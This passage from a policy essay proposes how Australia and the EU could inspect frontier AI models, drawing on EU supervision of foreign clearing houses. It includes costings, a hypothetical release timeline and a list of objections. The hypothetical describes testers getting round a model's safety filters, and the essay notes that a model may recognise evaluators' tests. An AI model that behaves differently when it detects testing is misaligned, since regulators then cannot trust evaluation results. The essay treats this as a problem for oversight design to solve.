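This is sensible for a small country, but Australia would inherit its partners' weaknesses. The UK AISI can lose access to a model, as it did to Mythos 5.1 in September, and CAISI, the American institute, might have little to report about a chatbot that harms teenagers, because it concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons. Existing cooperation also falls short of what the plan needs. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*, the joint exercises Australia has joined aim to improve how countries test models, including for data leaks and fraud by AI agents.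 They don't involve inspecting a named company on another government's behalf.

Australia would need written guarantees that partners may share results on unreleased models, that they will put Australian questions to the company, and that Australia regains its own right of access if a partner loses its place.

### How the EU supervises clearing houses abroad

European law already contains a regime of this kind for clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a financial contract and pay if one defaults. Banks in the EU clear a very large share of their euro interest-rate contracts through LCH, a London clearing house that the EU has been unable to supervise as a domestic firm since Brexit.

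Under rules adopted in 2019, a foreign clearing house may serve banks in the EU only if the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recognises it. The Commission must first find the home country's rules equivalent, and ESMA must have a cooperation agreement with the home supervisor. ESMA leaves the daily supervision of most foreign clearing houses to their home supervisors. For those important enough to threaten the EU's financial stability, ESMA can itself demand information, investigate, inspect premises abroad, and impose fines and daily penalties.

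The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can enter a clearing house's premises in London because the clearing house has consented. Before ESMA recognises a systemically important foreign clearing house, the clearing house must sign an unconditional promise to hand over any requested documents within three working days and to open its premises. It must also supply an independent lawyer's opinion that the promise is enforceable under its home law.

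As a last resort, the EU can refuse or withdraw recognition of a foreign clearing house. ESMA announced in October 2022 that it would withdraw recognition from six Indian clearing houses because the Indian authorities had not agreed to cooperation terms. India's central bank objected to foreign inspectors. French and German regulators then let their banks stay until October 2024, because the banks could not leave quickly without heavy losses. London's clearing houses were even harder to cut off. ESMA concluded in 2021 that some of their services were of substantial systemic importance to the EU, but that cutting them off would do more harm than good. The Commission has since extended their permission to June 2028, and a 2024 law makes some EU firms keep active accounts at clearing houses inside the EU.

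The signed promise would carry over best to AI. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a company that refuses access to weights in an American data centre risks only a fine. If a developer had to consent to inspection and provide a lawyer's opinion that American law allowed it before it could sell in the EU, Brussels would learn of any legal obstacle before Europeans came to depend on the model. ESMA's reliance on home supervisors also offers Australia a template, because it depends on a written agreement and ends if that agreement ends.

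No American agency has a duty to supervise frontier models, whereas the Bank of England has both a duty to supervise the clearing house LCH and legal powers over it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly tests what companies agree to show it. Until Congress creates a regulator, a European or Australian authority would have to rely on an American partner with less power than it has.

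The London case also shows that last-resort powers may go unused. The EU had clear legal authority to end recognition but held back because doing so would have harmed its own banks.

### Judging the risk

Staffing estimates usually assume that testers have somewhere to work. Failure First, a blog on AI testing, predicts that the Australian AISI will have to rely on infrastructure owned by the developers it is testing to examine the inside of frontier models at full scale. Testing on a company's machines keeps the weights safe but also lets the company watch the tests. The best compromise is probably a sealed room at the company's laboratory for work on the weights, with the testers' own logs going only to the regulator, and a separate secure network in the testers' own country for unfiltered models that the company serves remotely. The UK AISI's July accident shows why that network should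 have no open route to the internet.

Checking a developer's claims about training requires records from two sources. If the Commission could demand records from cloud companies as well as developers, an inspector could compare the two sets, as a tax office compares an employer's payroll records with a worker's tax return.

A regulator could check a developer's claims about its tests more easily if the developer filed a test plan before starting, listing each test, the number of attempts and the result that would delay release. The regulator could then see if the developer had dropped an awkward test. For the same reason, leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance. The regulator would also repeat a random sample of the tests itself.

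Employees are the other check on AI companies, but former staff told the British MPs that contracts and financial pressures discourage people from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A law could void such contract terms when an employee speaks to the regulator.

Once models have been tested, someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The MPs found that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The MPs want ministers to set the limit, the UK AISI to supply the evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the limit. This is a good division of labour because testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated hospital, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept.

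### Sanctions in steps

The policy groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked the Commission to use its "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. A range of measures helps because a regulator that has only severe penalties will seldom use them. A company that files a report late should face a penalty, but not one that threatens its whole business.

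The EU has most of the enforcement powers it would need. However, it cannot impose daily penalties on model providers, and it lacks a clear power to order missing safety work under Article 55. Australia could adopt the powers listed by British MPs, which include pausing dangerous training or testing, delaying or banning a release, and suspending a service.

Australia would also have to set its daily penalties carefully. The EU's maximum daily penalty for a chatbot maker would be about US$1.8 million for OpenAI. If Australia provides 1.5% of OpenAI's sales, that penalty is more than three times the company's Australian sales of roughly US$540,000 a day. A penalty of a fifth of Australian sales would be a significant loss but still leave OpenAI a reason to stay in the market.

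### A fallback for users

Users need a plan in case their own regulator withdraws a model or a foreign government restricts it. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* warns of foreign restrictions.

EU law has required banks since January 2025 to have exit plans for their most important technology suppliers. The same duty could cover hospitals, payment systems and government agencies that use frontier AI. Each would name a second supplier or an open-weight model running on its own machines, and would switch to it once a year to show that it works. The Australian committee also wants support for adapting open-weight models, though not only for emergencies.

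When a regulator withdraws a model, it could bar new customers at once and give critical users a few more weeks of access under closer monitoring. That delay would be risky if the fault were severe, so the regulator should be able to skip it.

Open-weight models need a different rule, because a regulator cannot stop one after its weights are published. The British MPs list irreversible release among their ten gaps. A longer notice period, perhaps 90 days, would be reasonable for these models, because developers cannot fix mistakes in copies that others have already downloaded.

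### An American release, step by step

Suppose an American company plans to release a new model on 1 March 2027. In the company's own tests, with the filters off, the model completes the UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in nine of ten attempts. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in three. The company thinks its filters will stop criminals from using this skill against hospitals. It sells a chatbot in the EU and Australia and has signed the Code of Practice, but it does not want outsiders to see the unfiltered model and will not postpone the release.

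| Step | EU today | Australia today | Under the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the model | Company notifies the Commission during training and sends a safety report before release | Only if the company or a partner chooses to tell | Notice when training starts and again 30 days before release |
| Get access | Stops here before release if the company relies on the research exemption; stronger power after release | Stops here; testers can buy an ordinary account after release | Evaluators already work in the laboratory |
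| Judge the risk | Small team, no fixed limit | Depends on partners' findings | Testers compare results with a limit set in advance |
| Require a change | Possible, probably in court | No regulator has the power | Order to delay or restrict the release |
| Stop the service | Legal power, never used | No power | Company may not sell the model; older models stay on sale |

In Brussels the company's best strategy is to delay. Until 1 March it can argue that the Act does not yet cover the model. From 2 March it can no longer do so, and the Commission can demand an unfiltered version, test it and order a withdrawal. But the model is already in use by then, and the Commission has to consult the AI Board, find a serious concern that will stand up in court and give the company a chance to reply. If nobody treats the case as an emergency, this could easily take months, and by then the company may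 have released a successor.

The Australian AISI can ask a company for access to a model but cannot compel it. If its British partner has tested the model and is free to share the results, the Australian Signals Directorate can warn hospitals. The six duties that ministers announced in November would add a compulsory evaluation, but so far they include no power to hold back a release.

Under the design, the evaluators read the test plan in January and the regulators get their formal notice on 30 January. British testers run the cyberattack tests and EU testers run the biological weapons tests. The British team finds a way round the filters in two days. Suppose ministers have already banned the general sale of any model if testers can get round its filters within a week and then complete the attack more than half the time. The regulators send the company their finding in mid-February, and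 the company can repair the filters, sell only to vetted defenders for a while, or appeal. If it releases the model anyway, it pays daily fines and then loses permission to sell that model. The ban doesn't disrupt any hospitals, because none has started using the model.

Even the full design would control only the European and Australian markets. If the company doesn't release the model there, criminals elsewhere can still use it against European and Australian hospitals. The US government could also forbid the company to show the model to foreigners. Regulators could then keep the model off their markets for lack of evidence, but they would have only public information about it.

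### What it would cost

A rough calculation can show the scale of one body that oversees six frontier companies and 24 important releases a year, assuming each employee costs A$350,000 a year, including pay, travel and office space.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resident evaluators | Four at each company, 24 people | A$8.4 million |
| Testing | Six people for six weeks on each release, about 20 people | A$7 million |
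| Checks on logs, computing and test claims | 20 people | A$7 million |
| Incident desk | Two posts, day and night, 11 people | A$3.9 million |
| Lawyers and investigators | 25 people | A$8.8 million |
| Security and management | 20 people | A$7 million |
| Computing | 256 rented chips for six weeks on each release, at US$3 an hour per chip | A$28 million |
| Secure rooms and networks | Lease and upkeep | A$10 million |

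The total is about A$80 million (US$53 million) for 120 people. That is nearly 11 times the Australian AISI's present budget and about three-fifths of the UK AISI's. The assumption about pay is the most doubtful. If hiring good testers raised the average cost per employee to A$700,000, the total would rise to about A$122 million.

Australia could spend less by sharing the work. If it supplied a quarter of the resident evaluators, did a quarter of the testing and kept everything else, it would need 87 people and about A$47 million. That fits the advice of specialists in a January 2026 Good Ancestors survey, reported by Failure First. Of the 139 AI safety professionals surveyed, 77% recommended at least $25 million a year for the Australian institute, and more than half recommended over $50 million.

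A levy on industry could pay for part of it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud companies and data centre operators. If Australia accounts for 1.5% of Alphabet's and OpenAI's sales, the levy would raise about A$230 million a year from those two companies alone. But the academy wants the money for public computing, and the US government would probably respond to a levy on revenue as it did to Canada's digital tax.

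A supervision fee is easier to defend. Foreign clearing houses pay ESMA's costs, and nobody seriously calls that a tariff. Split equally among six companies, Australia's A$47 million would come to about A$8 million each. For OpenAI that could be nearly 3% of its Australian sales, so charging by turnover would be fairer. Parliament should still set the regulator's budget for several years at a time and collect the fees separately. Otherwise a company could reduce its inspectors' funding by withholding its fee or leaving.

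### Objections

The most serious objection is security. Every extra person with access to a frontier model is another person a spy could bribe or a thief could impersonate, and American officials may not want foreign governments' staff in the laboratories. Under American export rules, an Australian evaluator who could copy the weights might also need a licence from the department that shut off Anthropic's models in June. But evaluators can do most of their work without being able to copy anything. They need to run the model, read its logs and talk to staff, and they can experiment on the weights inside the company's own systems. Security clearances and a limit on the number of evaluators would reduce the remaining risk. Washington could still refuse, and then only the threat of losing European customers would give the company a reason to argue for the evaluators' access.

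Companies also object, reasonably, to repeating the same tests for different regulators. If ten countries each test a model for six weeks in turn, the testing may last longer than the model is in use. Regulators can divide the work, as in the example, and accept one another's results. Some repetition is still useful, because two teams rarely find the same way round a filter, and a model that recognises one team's tests may not recognise another's. A regulator that accepts a partner's result should therefore keep the right to repeat part of it.

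Delay is a more serious objection. Laboratories now release new versions every few weeks, and a 30-day wait for each would keep better tools from people defending hospitals as well as from attackers. The full procedure should therefore apply only to models clearly stronger than any the company has already cleared. A short notice should be enough for the rest. Companies would then have an incentive to understate improvements, and the resident evaluators would be best placed to notice.
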